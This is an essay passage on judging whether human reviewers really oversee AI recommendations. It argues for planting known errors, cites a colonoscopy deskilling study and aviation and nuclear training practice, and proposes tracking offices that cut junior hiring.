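An override rate alone doesn't show what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch. If reviewers change 1% of recommendations, the AI may be wrong 1% of the time and the reviewers may catch every error, or it may be wrong 5% of the time and they may catch a fifth of its errors. Planting 100 known errors would distinguish the two cases, because reviewers would catch nearly all of them in the first and about 20 in the second. Anthropic's figure of one blocked action in 47,000 is ambiguous in the same way.

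Job titles are an equally poor guide to who is qualified, because experienced people can lose skills too. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so the study is not evidence about people who never get a junior post. It also compared two periods without assigning AI at random, so something other than AI may explain the drop. But it is a reason to test whether senior staff can still do the work unaided instead of assuming they can.

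Some industries already guard against skill loss. Yu and Moon point out that the US aviation regulator urges airlines to let pilots practise flying manually, and that nuclear plant operators must train regularly on simulators. These measures keep qualified people in practice, but a profession that has stopped recruiting would also need to train new people.

The most useful study would track offices that cut their junior intake and similar offices that kept it, all using the same AI. If reviewers in both groups caught the same share of planted errors, and the same kinds of decisions still needed a person's approval, the cuts would not yet have reduced human control. Because promotion can take ten years, researchers would also need to count the people on course to become reviewers, and test what they can do without AI, long before the current reviewers retire.
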